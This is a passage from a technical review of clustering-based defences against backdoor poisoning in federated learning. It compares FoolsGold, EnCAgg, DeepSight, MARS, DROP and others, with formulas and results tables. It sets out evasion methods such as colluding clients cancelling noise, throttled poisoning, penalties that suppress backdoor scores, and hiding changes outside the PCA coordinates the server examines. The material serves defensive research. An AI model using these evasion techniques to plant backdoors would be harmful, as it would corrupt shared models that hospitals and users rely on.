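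*FedSurrogate* chose its cutoff of 0.4 by comparing detection rates on CIFAR-10, where it was known which clients were malicious. A cutoff of 0.1 would have rejected 24.7% of honest clients, but a real server couldn't discover this because it doesn't know which clients are honest. An attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor raised the false-rejection rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%, though the backdoor still failed. The method stopped working well when attackers exceeded 35% of clients. The attack success rate was 15% when 40% of clients were attackers and 75% when 45% were.

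### Choosing between precision and later correction

Nguyen and colleagues say they set up *FLAME*'s clustering to remove only the most harmful poisoned models and handle the rest with clipping and noise. The aim is sensible, but the majority-cluster rule does not achieve it, because it can reject a third of the honest clients while admitting attackers who stay close to the majority.

A filter that rejects only the clearest cases is better when honest clients hold data that nobody else has and later steps can make a missed attack harmless. The hospitals hold such data, and the IoT tests suggest that clipping and noise can sometimes make missed attacks harmless. But in Chen and colleagues' tests on language models, noise weak enough to leave the model usable did not stop the attacks. A server in that position has more reason to work on accurate detection.

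Later correction also lowers the model's accuracy, because the server adds noise in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. If attacks are rare and the filter makes few mistakes, that permanent loss may do more harm than the occasional missed attacker. And when thousands of phones hold similar data, the server can reject many honest ones without much harm, provided it does not keep rejecting the same ones.

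Readmitting clients that were wrongly flagged is a less demanding correction, but it helps only if the second check uses evidence that the first did not. In *FedSurrogate*, both checks compare a client with the others in the same training process, so enough attackers can distort both.

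## Judging a cluster by its size, tightness or position

A clustering algorithm returns unlabelled groups, so the server needs a labelling rule to decide which to trust. The simplest rules use only the updates and are based on how many clients a group has, how closely its members agree, or where it lies.

### Size and random selection

Most clustering defences, including *FLAME*, treat the largest cluster as honest, on the assumption that most clients are honest. This assumption has to hold for the clients selected in each round, which random selection cannot guarantee.

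Suppose a share $q$ of a very large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients. The chance that at least five of them are attackers is

$$P(X \geq 5) = \sum_{i=5}^{10} \binom{10}{i} q^i (1-q)^{10-i}$$

For $q = 0.2$, the chances of exactly five, six and seven attackers are 2.64%, 0.55% and 0.08%, which add up to about 3.3%. The total rises to 15% for $q = 0.3$ and 37% for $q = 0.4$. A small population lowers the risk slightly, because each attacker the server picks leaves fewer attackers among the remaining clients. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the chance is 2.5% instead of 3.3%.

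The majority rule fails when five of the ten clients are attackers. *FLAME* requires a cluster of at least six clients, so any cluster it accepts then contains at least one attacker. With six or more attackers, which happens in about 0.6% of rounds at $q = 0.2$, the whole cluster can be malicious.

Training takes many rounds, so small risks add up. If each round has a chance $P$ of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad round in $W$ independent rounds is $1 - (1-P)^W$ (Maric and Abbas, 2026, *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*). If 20% of clients are attackers, the chance that at least one round in 100 includes five or more attackers is 96%, and the chance that at least one includes six or more is 47%. A bad round does not always mean a successful attack, which also depends on what the attackers send and on the state of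 the model.

Selecting more clients per round helps a lot when attackers are rare, but much less when they are common. The table gives the chance that at least half of the selected clients are malicious:

| Clients per round | 20% attackers | 30% attackers | 40% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 15% | 37% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 24% |
| 50 | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 9.8% |

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a sample size that keeps attackers below half in all $T$ rounds with probability at least $p$:

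$$\hat{n} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(4T/(1-p)\right)}{D} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4q(1-q)}$$

The server needs 26 clients per round for a 99% chance of success over 500 rounds if 10% of clients are malicious, 57 if 20% are, and about 600 if 40% are. The formula is cautious, but sampling too few clients can make training fail. When Allouah and colleagues trained a model on FEMNIST with 30 attackers among 150 clients, training failed if the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. They used a robust averaging rule rather than clustering, but it also relied on an honest majority in each round.

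These calculations assume that attackers and honest clients are equally likely to take part. Maric and Abbas also consider attackers who are available more often. If $f$ of $N$ clients are malicious, and attackers and honest clients take part with probabilities $p_B$ and $p_H$, the expected share of attackers in a round is roughly

$$\frac{f p_B}{f p_B + (N-f) p_H}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 phones are malicious and always online, while each honest phone is online 10% of the time. Then 100 malicious phones and about 90 honest ones are available, so attackers make up about 53% of the available phones but only 10% of the population. Maric and Abbas suggest that the server limit the weight of clients that take part unusually often and postpone rounds with too few clients. Postponing would not help here because attackers are already the majority of available phones.

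Experiments often avoid the problem by having every client take part in every round. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) does so explicitly because random selection could pick more attackers than honest clients. Chen and colleagues also used all ten clients in every round when they tested *FedGraph*. These results may overstate how well a majority rule would work in a large system that selects clients at random.

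The server can also keep old updates. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, argue that if attackers dominate a round, no rule that uses only that round's updates can reliably separate them from honest clients. Their server stores a running average of each client's past gradients and combines the stored averages of absent clients with the new ones from participating clients, so the attackers' share is the same as in the whole population. With 20% attackers and only 10% of clients taking part in each round, this method was the most accurate of those they tested on CIFAR-10.

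A clustering filter could use stored updates in the same way, but the server would need to store a vector for every client that is recent enough to be useful. Allouah and colleagues point out that a large system may select each client only a few times. Stored updates also do not help if most clients in the whole population are malicious.

### Tightness and the two opposite beliefs

Some defences treat close agreement between clients as a sign of honesty, and others treat it as a sign of an attack. *FLAME*, by Nguyen and colleagues, keeps the densest majority and rejects the outliers. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, treat close agreement as suspicious in their defence, FoolsGold. They expect honest clients to differ because their data differ, while clients controlled by one attacker push the model towards the same goal.

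FoolsGold gives each client a weight between 0 and 1 instead of sorting clients into groups:

1. The server adds up all the updates each client has sent so far, so that random variation between rounds averages out.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, giving more weight to the output-layer features that matter most for predictions. Client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client is $v_i$.
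3. If client $j$ has a higher top similarity than client $i$, the server multiplies the similarity between them by $v_i / v_j$ when it scores client $i$. This protects an honest client that happens to resemble one of several attackers.
4. It sets $\alpha_i$ to one minus client $i$'s highest remaining similarity, then divides every $\alpha_i$ by the largest one.
5. It turns $\alpha_i$ into a weight with the formula below, replacing results under 0 with 0 and results over 1 with 1.

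$$\text{weight}_i = \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the value used in the main experiments, a client gets no weight if $\alpha_i$ is below about 0.38 and full weight if it is above about 0.62.

For example, suppose two attackers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.5 to one of them. The third step reduces the honest client's similarity to $0.5 \times 0.5/0.95 = 0.26$. If another honest client has no similarity to any other client, the largest α is 1. The attackers then have an α of 0.05 and get no weight, while both honest clients get full weight.

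Fung and colleagues first showed how easily an attack could succeed without a defence. Ten honest clients each held images of a different MNIST digit, and attackers relabelled ones as sevens. One attacker caused the model to misclassify 36% of ones as sevens, and two attackers raised this to 96%. Only one honest client held any ones, so the two attackers had twice its influence on how the model classified that digit.

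FoolsGold stopped five attackers on all four datasets in the paper, which covered digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews. It even worked on MNIST with 990 attackers and only ten honest clients, where any majority rule would have trusted the attackers. It could do this because the attackers' updates closely resembled one another and the honest clients' updates did not.

Fung and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data overlapped. Honest clients and attackers each held anything from a single class to an even mix of all classes, and the attack success rate stayed below 1% in every combination on digits and faces. Even when honest clients all had the same mix, their updates stayed distinct because each client trained on different random batches.

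FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. In the network-traffic test with one attacker, it penalised an honest client that resembled the attacker. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which can remove a lone outlier. In a test with five coordinated attackers and one independent attacker, the combination stopped both attacks, while each defence alone missed one.

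The formula causes a worse problem when honest clients agree closely. Suppose nine honest clients have a similarity of 0.77 to one another, and an attacker resembles none of them. The attacker has an α of 1, and the honest clients have an α of 0.23. FoolsGold then gives the attacker full weight and the honest clients none, so the attacker controls the model. If all ten clients were honest and equally similar, dividing by the largest α would give them all full weight, but a single unusual client prevents this.

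Which belief is right therefore depends on whether the honest clients or the attackers agree more closely:

| Honest updates | Poisoned updates | Trusting the densest group | Distrusting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Scattered | Works if honest clients are the majority | May reject most honest clients |
| Scattered | Similar | May accept the attackers | Works if there are several attackers |
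| Similar | Similar | Works if honest clients are the majority | May reject both groups |
| Scattered | Scattered | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The evidence mostly fits this pattern. In the filter comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, FoolsGold worked well on Reddit, where users write differently from one another, and failed on CIFAR-10, where the clients' data were more alike. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum, which selects updates with close neighbours, removed honest clients when their data differed and the attackers were more alike. *FLAME* did the same when Chen and colleagues tested it on language models.

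Chen and colleagues describe excessive agreement as the sign of an attack on language models, but *FedGraph* does not use agreement itself to label clients. In the example round with similar honest clients, a server that rejected the clients with the most links would have rejected all the honest ones.

Which side agrees more closely can also depend on the number of attackers. Gai, Wang and colleagues designed *FedAMM* for cases where most clients are malicious. It scores a model by how much its most and least important weights overlap with those of the other clients' models and the shared model. Earlier work had found that honest models shared these weights and malicious models did not. Gai and colleagues found the reverse when attackers were the majority, so *FedAMM* treats high overlap as suspicious. In one test with 60% attackers, the malicious models clustered together and some honest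 ones lay far away.

*FedAMM* adds up the scores in each cluster and accepts the cluster with the lowest total. With 80% attackers, it kept the attack success rate to 1.1% on MNIST and 5.5% on CIFAR-10, while most other defences failed once more than half the clients were attackers. But adding scores favours small clusters. If every model had a score of 1, a cluster of 20 attackers would total 20 and a cluster of 80 honest clients would total 80, so the server would accept the attackers' updates. Gai and colleagues also report good results when attackers are a minority, which is hard to explain by the summed scores alone. *FedAMM* also clips the accepted updates and adds noise, which may have helped.

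### Position relative to a reference

A server can also judge a cluster by its distance from a reference point, usually the previous shared model or the median of the current updates. The reasoning is that an honest client makes a modest correction to the model, while an attacker has to move it towards a different goal.

In the earlier example of eleven clients on a line, the median is 0.6. The six ordinary clients lie within 0.6 of it, the two attackers lie 2.5 and 2.6 away, and the three unusual honest clients lie 9.4 to 9.6 away. Any cutoff that rejects the attackers also rejects the unusual honest clients. A looser cutoff of 5 would accept both attackers and reject those three honest clients. If the positions represent changes from the previous shared model, measuring distance from that model gives the same order.

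Honest clients with rare data tend to lie far from both the shared model and the median. The shared model has mostly learned from other clients' data, so it makes larger errors on theirs, and their training moves the weights farther. They are also too few to shift the median much.

Two surveys describe rejecting such clients as a fairness problem. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) notes that unusual data often contain valuable information, and *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites research showing that these rejections particularly affect minority groups. Allouah and colleagues also acknowledge a trade-off between robustness and including minority perspectives.

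Attackers can also stay close to the reference on purpose, which is probably why the length-based version of *FLDetector* rejected honest clients instead of attackers. The previous model becomes a worse reference once an attack has succeeded, because it already contains the backdoor and needs little further change to keep it. Honest clients might then have to move farther from it than the attackers do.

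However, a limit on distance from the previous model, like clipping, restricts how far attackers can move the model in a single round, even if the server mislabels clients. Attackers can still repeat the attack in later rounds.

### The same updates from honest clients and attackers

A more fundamental problem is that none of these rules can distinguish honest clients with unusual data from attackers who submit the same updates those clients would. Suppose 90 hospitals send similar updates and another 10 send updates that lie far away but close to one another. The server would receive the same 100 vectors whether the 10 are honest hospitals that treat a rare disease or attackers who have worked out what such hospitals would send and submit exactly that.

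A rule that uses only those vectors must treat the ten clients the same way in both cases. If it accepts them with probability $a$, it wrongly rejects the honest hospitals with probability $1-a$ in the first case and wrongly accepts the attackers with probability $a$ in the second, so the two error rates add to 100%. A more sophisticated clustering algorithm cannot reduce this total, because the vectors contain nothing that distinguishes the cases.

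The argument applies to ordinary poisoning too. In next-word prediction, some users may really complete a phrase with the name of a product they like. Attackers who want the model to advertise that product could train on the same sentences and send the same updates. The server cannot tell the two groups apart because it cannot see whether the sentences reflect what real users write.

The problem also limits how accurate the average can be. Let the similar updates lie at 0 and a share δ of the updates lie at $d$. If everyone is honest, the correct average is $\delta d$. If the distant clients are attackers, it is 0. The server has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least $\delta d/2$ in one of them. When everyone is honest, the variance among the updates is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)d^2$, so the squared error in the worse case is at least

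$$\left(\frac{\delta d}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}$$

If 10% of the updates are at a distance of 10, the server's error must be at least 0.5 in one case. This minimum error grows with the share of suspicious clients and the differences among honest ones.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* uses the same reasoning to prove a lower bound on the error of the trained model. The bound holds however many gradients the clients compute and however long training lasts. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a similar bound from two learning problems with different best models. A robust aggregation rule can return the same result for both problems, so the training method cannot distinguish them.

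If attackers may make up half the clients, the argument works even when all the honest clients are identical. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) places half of the clients at −1 and half at 1, and either half could be the honest one. A method that guaranteed an answer within 0.5 of the honest position would have to return a number within 0.5 of both −1 and 1, which is impossible. This example fails if attackers must be fewer than half of the clients, because the honest clients are then the majority, but the example with the ten hospitals still works.

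Each labelling rule avoids the impossibility by adding assumptions that the updates cannot confirm:

| Rule | Assumption about honest clients | Assumption about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the largest group | They are similar enough to form one group | They cannot form a larger group in any round |
| Trust the densest group | They agree more closely than attackers do | They are scattered or too few to form the group |
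| Distrust close agreement | Their updates are not unusually alike | Several of them share a goal and do not hide it |
| Trust updates near a reference | Their data do not take them far from it | They must move far from it to do damage |

All four rules would probably reject the ten distant hospitals, which is correct if they are attackers but wrong if they treat a rare disease. *Robust Distributed Learning* shows that any meaningful guarantee requires a limit on how much honest clients may differ, and setting that limit raises the same conflict. A tight limit reduces the possible error from attacks, but honest clients with rare data are more likely to exceed it.

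### Whether real attacks look different

One could object that the hospital example describes a worst case, and that real attackers rarely send exactly what an honest minority would send. *EnCAgg* reports that malicious gradients generally differ more from honest ones than honest ones differ from each other, and that malicious gradients are also more alike. If this held reliably, a server could often find the attackers in practice, even though doing so is impossible in general.

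The FoolsGold tests support this reply for attackers who share a goal and make no effort to hide it. Fung and colleagues also tested attackers who do hide it. A pair of attackers with poisoned updates $a_1$ and $a_2$ can add the same random vector $z$ to one and subtract it from the other:

$$(a_1 + z) + (a_2 - z) = a_1 + a_2$$

The two updates no longer resemble each other, but their combined effect is unchanged. On MNIST, this attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared every feature but failed when it compared only the most important 10% or fewer. The attackers had put their noise in features that hardly mattered, such as the black edges of the images. But when FoolsGold compared only the top 1%, honest clients began to look like colluding attackers, and accuracy fell.

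In another attack, the malicious clients tracked their own similarity and sent poison only when it was below a threshold. FoolsGold caught them if the threshold was above 0.27. With a threshold of 0.01 they could avoid detection, but they rarely sent poison, and to succeed they needed at least ten attackers for every honest client working against them.

Other attacks lose little effectiveness by staying close to honest updates. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor that made a model classify planes as horses when the image contained a small mark. One fifth of the clients were malicious, and their poisoned examples amounted to only 1.25% of the clean ones. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 86% to 97% of the time across ten CIFAR-10 training setups that differed in learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data.

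Syros and colleagues tested seven existing defences in ten setups, and none protected consistently in all of them. The median and Multi-Krum failed because the poisoned updates stayed close to the typical honest ones, and FoolsGold was largely ineffective. FLAME did reasonably well in some setups but failed at low learning rates, where clients make small changes and poisoned updates differ less from honest ones. Their own defence, DROP, reduced the average attack success rate to 1.9%, but it combines clustering with penalty scores that carry over between rounds and a step that cleans the shared model.

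How distinctive an attack looks therefore depends on ordinary training settings as well as the attacker's skill. Syros and colleagues found these differences with IID data, which should make attackers easier to separate from honest clients. When clients' data differed, most defences, including *DROP*, struggled to stop stealthy attacks completely on the more complex datasets.

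## Judging a cluster by evidence beyond its geometry

A server can also label a cluster using evidence other than its size, tightness or position. This evidence can come from a few clients known to be honest, traces that a backdoor leaves inside a model, records of earlier rounds, or checks of the models by other clients. It can expose attackers even when they form the largest group, but each kind depends on its own assumption.

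### Known honest clients in EnCAgg

*EnCAgg* requires the server to know at least two honest clients. A hospital network might run a few of the clients itself, for example. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It reduces every update to two coordinates with PCA.
2. It measures the distance between every pair of known clients and uses one of the shortest as the DBSCAN radius ε. With five known clients there are ten pairs, and the default setting picks the second-shortest distance.
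3. It runs DBSCAN and trusts the cluster that contains the two known clients who set the radius. If DBSCAN marks them as noise but finds several clusters, the server trusts the one whose centre is nearest to them.
4. It drops any member of the trusted cluster that is more than 3ε from every known client, so attackers cannot build a long chain of updates leading away from the honest ones.
5. It uses a small neural network to generate artificial points around the edge of the trusted cluster, then runs DBSCAN again with these points and the clients previously marked as noise. An honest client just out of reach can now join the cluster through the artificial points.
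6. It averages the original updates of the real clients in the trusted cluster.

Because the radius comes from the current round, it shrinks or grows with the honest updates, which a fixed radius cannot do.

The *EnCAgg* tests on CIFAR-10 used 20 clients and two attacks that stay close to the honest updates. Little Is Enough shifts the average slightly in the wrong direction, and Min-Max does as much damage as it can within a limited distance. DPFLA and FLGuardian are K-means defences that rely on an honest majority. The table gives main-task accuracy:

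| Attack | Malicious clients | No defence | DPFLA | FLGuardian | *EnCAgg* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.0% | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| Little Is Enough | 10% | 37.1% | 39.5% | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Min-Max | 10% | 43.3% | 41.4% | 80.1% | 80.6% |
| Little Is Enough | 60% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 16.6% | 80.7% |
| Min-Max | 60% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 16.6% | 80.4% |

When few clients were malicious, the known clients gave *EnCAgg* little advantage over FLGuardian. When 60% were malicious, only *EnCAgg* still worked. On a news-recommendation task, *EnCAgg* lost less than three percentage points on the main measure of ranking quality, even with 80% malicious clients.

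However, these percentages are upper limits, because each malicious client decides in every round whether to poison its update. If 12 of the 20 clients were malicious and each poisoned half the time, at least half of the updates would be poisoned in only about 2% of rounds. The paper does not give how often malicious clients poisoned their updates, so the tests may have included few rounds in which most updates were poisoned.

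The artificial points contributed little. On the news task with 10% attackers, removing them lowered performance by about 0.1 points, while removing PCA lowered it by about 0.7.

PCA also gives attackers a way to avoid detection, since the server clusters updates using two coordinates but averages millions. An attacker can match an honest client on those two coordinates and hide the damage in the rest. When 60% of clients tried this, accuracy was 94.7% with *EnCAgg* and 73.1% with plain averaging. The attack may have failed because PCA keeps the directions with the most variation. If many attackers make a large change in a hidden direction, that direction becomes one of the two that the server examines.

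The known clients also have to be typical. Of the eleven clients on a line, six are ordinary honest clients from 0 to 1.0, three are unusual honest clients around 10, and two are attackers near −2. If the server knows that the clients at 0.2, 0.6 and 10.1 are honest, the radius is the shortest distance between them, 0.4. With the paper's minimum of five points, DBSCAN puts the six ordinary clients in one cluster and marks the other five as noise.

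The server then rejects both attackers and all three unusual clients, including the one at 10.1 known to be honest. The artificial points are unlikely to help because the generator spreads them evenly in all directions, so points far enough out to reach the unusual clients could reach the attackers first.

### Signs of narrow training data in DeepSight

In *DeepSight*, Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) look for signs of what each client trained on. They reason that an attacker must devote much of its training data to the backdoor, so a few labels dominate that data, while honest clients' data are more varied.

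The server estimates this variety from the output layer. For each class $i$, it adds up the absolute changes in the output neuron's bias and incoming weights to get $E_i$, and then computes that class's share of the squared total:

$$C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

For each client, the server counts the classes whose $C_i$ exceeds a set fraction of that client's largest $C_i$. The fraction is 1% or one divided by the number of classes, whichever is larger. The server flags a model if its count is less than half the median.

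With ten classes, the cutoff is 10% of the largest squared change. Suppose an honest client holds data from only two classes, and the output neurons for those classes change by 10 each while the other eight change by 2. The squared changes are 100 and 4, so the cutoff is 10 and only two classes exceed it. If the median count across clients is ten, the server flags this honest client.

The opposite problem can occur if most honest clients hold only two classes. The median count might then fall to two, which would make the cutoff one. No model could fall below that cutoff, because each model's largest value exceeds a fraction of itself and so gives the model a count of at least one.

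A flag alone does not decide whether the server rejects a model. The server also groups models that seem to come from similar data, as follows:

1. It runs HDBSCAN on the cosine distances between changes in the output biases, and again on the $C_i$ values.
2. It feeds 20,000 random inputs to each client's model and to the shared model, compares their predictions, and runs HDBSCAN on the results. It does this three times with different random inputs, so it needs no real data.
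3. For each clustering, it gives two clients a distance of 0 if they share a cluster and 1 if they do not. It averages these distances, counting the three runs with random inputs as one.
4. It runs HDBSCAN once more on the averages to get the final clusters.
5. It accepts a whole cluster if fewer than a third of its members have flags, and otherwise rejects the whole cluster.

For example, the server accepts all 12 members of a cluster with three flags but rejects all five members of a cluster with two flags. Grouping can therefore correct a wrong flag if most similar clients have none. It does not help if ten honest clients hold the same narrow data, because all ten would be flagged and would probably share a cluster.

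This method still needs an honest majority, although the honest clients do not have to form one large cluster. If most models were poisoned, the median count would reflect the attackers' data, and few of their models would have counts below half the median.

In Rieger and colleagues' main tests, on Reddit posts and household-device traffic, the filter rejected every poisoned model and accepted every honest one. An earlier version of *FLAME* rejected many honest clients in the same tests.

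The filter is weaker when only a small share of each attacker's data is poisoned. It caught none of the 25 attackers when that share was 5%, and it missed six at 8% or 10%. The next step, which clips long updates to the median length, still stopped the backdoor in these tests.

Attackers can also add variety by training several bad behaviours at once. Rieger and colleagues tested this with different stages of an attack by Mirai, malware that infects household devices. The figures are attack success rates averaged over nine types of device:

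| Mirai stages in the backdoor | No defence | Filter only | Clipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 41.5% | 31.2% | 0.6% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 42.9% | 11.5% | 1.1% |

The filter works best against simple backdoors, while clipping works best against complex ones. Attackers might also try to leave the output layer unchanged, but poisoned models trained this way failed to learn the backdoor at all in a test with up to 100,000 passes over the local data.

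The server doesn't have to reject a fixed share of clients, so it can accept all of them when nobody attacks. Training with the defence started slightly more slowly than training without it, but soon reached similar accuracy.

### Backdoor scores in MARS

*MARS* instead looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive to their input. A backdoored model should have some, because the backdoor has to turn a small trigger into a large change in the output. The server can't directly measure how much each neuron reacts to the trigger, because it has neither the trigger nor any data.

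Instead, it computes how much each neuron could react, using the neuron's Lipschitz constant. This is the largest possible change in output per unit of change in input:

$$L = \max_{u \neq v} \frac{|h(u) - h(v)|}{\|u - v\|}$$

Here $h(u)$ and $h(v)$ are the neuron's outputs for two inputs $u$ and $v$. If the neuron computes a weighted sum, $L$ is the length of its weight vector. The measure is indirect, because a neuron can be sensitive for reasons other than a backdoor. The server keeps the highest 5% of the scores in each layer and joins them into one list per client.

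It then divides the clients into two groups with a version of K-means that compares lists by Wasserstein distance. For two lists of equal length, the server can compute this distance by sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between matching positions. Suppose two backdoored models have scores of (9, 2, 2) and (2, 9, 2), and an honest one has (2, 2, 2). The backdoored models are 9.9 apart in Euclidean distance but 7 from the honest one. In Wasserstein distance, they are 0 apart and 2.3 from the honest one. Wasserstein distance is useful here because the same backdoor can end up in different neurons on different clients.

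The server trusts the group whose average list has the smaller norm, meaning lower scores overall. This choice does not depend on the number of clients in each group, so it does not require an honest majority. In tests on CIFAR-10, *MARS* caught every attacker and rejected no honest clients as the share of attackers rose from 10% to 95%.

K-means would split the clients even if nobody were attacking, so the server first checks how far apart the two groups' average lists are. If the distance is below a threshold, it accepts everyone. The threshold worked as follows on CIFAR-10:

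| Threshold | Attackers caught | Honest clients rejected under attack | Honest clients rejected with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 42.7% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 8.2% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.00 | 63.6% | 0% | 0% |

The default is 0.03, the lowest value that avoided false rejections. A higher value within the safe range would leave more room for differences among honest clients. A round with only attackers would also look uniform, so the server would accept them all.

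Attackers who know about the defence can train with a penalty, λ, on high scores. The paper tested this with 20% attackers, using the normal rule and a version that trusts the larger group instead:

| Penalty λ | Group trusted | Attackers caught | Honest clients rejected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Lower scores | 100% | 0% | 9.6% |
| 0.01 | Larger | 100% | 0% | 9.8% |
| 0.05 | Lower scores | 0% | 97.5% | 100% |
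| 0.05 | Larger | 100% | 0% | 9.3% |

(A rate near 10% means the backdoor had no effect, because the test counts trigger inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class.)

With the stronger penalty, the attackers' scores fell below the honest ones. K-means still separated the groups almost perfectly, but the server trusted the wrong one, and main-task accuracy fell to 10%. Trusting the larger group fixed this but again required most clients to be honest. Neither rule works if most clients are attackers who also suppress their scores.

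To save time, the implementation of *MARS* does not score fully connected layers, including the output layer, and this caused the same mistake. When attackers changed only an unscored layer, the server accepted all of them and rejected every honest client. The backdoor did not work in that test, though, because changing that layer alone was not enough to plant it.

### Penalties and profiles from earlier rounds

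*DROP*, by Syros and colleagues, uses each client's history. In every round, the server merges the closest groups of updates until only two remain, then flags the clients in the smaller one. It chooses which groups to merge using the same formula that explains which groups K-means combines, so it tends to make similar mistakes.

The server then updates each client's penalty score π, using a penalty $p$ and a reward $r$:

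$$\pi \leftarrow \begin{cases} \pi + p & \text{if the server flags the client} \\ \max(0,\ \pi - r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper describes an average that includes only clients with a score of zero, but its algorithm is more lenient and excludes clients only once their score reaches a threshold. The server can also permanently ban repeat offenders.

These scores help when the server randomly selects more attackers than honest clients. If 40% of all clients are attackers and the server picks 20 clients per round, this happens in about 13% of rounds. The server then flags the honest clients, but it still excludes attackers who have penalties from earlier rounds.

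Using clients' scores from earlier rounds works only if the server was right in most of those rounds. In the first round, every score is zero, so the history doesn't help. Cooperating attackers could also send honest updates until the server happens to select enough of them to form a majority, then all send poisoned updates with no record of earlier attacks.

Honest clients need to avoid frequent flags, too. Suppose $p = r$ and the server flags an honest client at random in a share $f$ of its rounds, where $f$ is below one half. In the long run, its score is zero in this share of rounds:

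$$\frac{1-2f}{1-f}$$

At $f = 0.1$, the client contributes in 89% of its rounds, and at $f = 0.4$ in 33%. When $f$ is 0.5 or more, its score tends to keep growing. In the eleven-client example, the two final groups are the eight clients on the left, including both attackers, and the three unusual honest clients. The server would penalise those three in every round and would not penalise the attackers.

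*DROP* ends with a step that can remove a backdoor the filter missed. The server trains a fresh copy of the shared model to imitate the accepted clients' average predictions on generated images. The server needs a small clean dataset, typically no larger than one client's, to generate suitable images.

Syros and colleagues also tested DROPlet, a version without this last step, which shows how much clustering and penalties achieve by themselves. With 20% attackers and IID data on CIFAR-10, the attack success rates were:

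| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | No defence | DROPlet | *DROP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 85.5% | 91.3% | 1.3% |
| 2.5 | 96.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Clustering and penalties were enough when the attackers used more poison, but they failed against the subtlest attack. A client's record doesn't help if the clustering never detects the client's poisoned updates.

The final step stopped that attack, but it lowered accuracy even with no attackers, from 87.6% to 76.1%, compared with 87.3% for DROPlet. DROPlet's small drop in accuracy suggests that wrongly flagging honest clients did little harm in this setting, where the clients' data were similar.

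*GShield* learns a profile of honest updates in early rounds and compares later updates with it. Those early rounds have to be mostly free of poison, or the attackers' updates will count as normal. They also have to include every important kind of honest client. If a hospital with unusual patients joins later, its honest updates could fall outside the profile.

Such a profile can also become outdated. Honest updates get shorter during training, so a server that relied on raw lengths from early rounds would judge later updates by the wrong standard. Updating the profile solves this problem but lets attackers shift it gradually.

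### Checks by other clients

Clients have real data, which the server lacks. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), clients analyse how neurons in the hidden layers of one another's models behave and report on individual models. The server removes poisoned models through repeated pruning.

In BaFFLe, an earlier defence, randomly chosen clients test the combined model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. Rieger and colleagues point out that these clients can spot a backdoor only if they have enough trigger inputs or if the backdoor also harms ordinary predictions. Honest clients are unlikely to have trigger inputs, and a careful attacker avoids harming ordinary predictions. *CrowdGuard* examines hidden layers, which could help because a poisoned model may process ordinary inputs differently even when it gives the right answers.

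Rieger and colleagues also note that BaFFLe does not work if a few clients' data differ from most voters' data. Any check by other clients carries a similar risk. An honest model trained on a rare disease may behave strangely on records from hospitals that have never treated it, and those hospitals' honest reports could then count against the model.

Attackers can also act as examiners and report that poisoned models are good or that honest ones are poisoned. The server then has to decide which reports to trust, as it did with the updates. Following the majority works only if most examiners are honest. The server also has to control the privacy risk of showing examiners individual models, which can reveal something about their training data.

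### The assumptions compared

The defences differ in what they ask of the server and in how they treat a round without attackers:

| Defence | What the server needs | What it trusts | Does it need an honest majority? | With no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EnCAgg* | At least two known honest clients | The cluster containing or nearest to known clients | No | Can accept everyone, but may reject unusual clients |
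| *DeepSight* | The clients' models | Clusters in which under a third of models have flags | Yes | Can accept everyone, but may reject clients with few classes |
| *MARS* | The clients' models and a suitable threshold | The group with lower backdoor scores | No | Accepts everyone if the two groups are close enough |
| *DROP* | Client records and a small clean dataset | The larger group, except clients with penalties | Yes, overall and in most rounds | Always flags the smaller group |
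| *GShield* | Representative early rounds with little poison | Updates that fit the early profile | Depends on the early rounds | May reject honest clients outside the profile |
| *CrowdGuard* | Clients that examine models on their own data | Models that pass the clients' checks | Yes, among examiners, if the majority decides | May reject models that seem strange to examiners |

In the earlier example, the ten distant hospitals may treat a rare disease, or they may be attackers copying the updates of hospitals that do. This example shows what each defence assumes instead of relying on similarity or a simple majority.

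*DeepSight* and *MARS* must treat both cases alike, because they calculate their scores from the updates and the shared model. Both assume that attackers cannot plant a backdoor without narrowing their data or making neurons more sensitive. This is more specific than assuming that attackers' updates lie far from honest ones, and it is harder to evade. But it does not cover an attack whose updates match honest ones completely.

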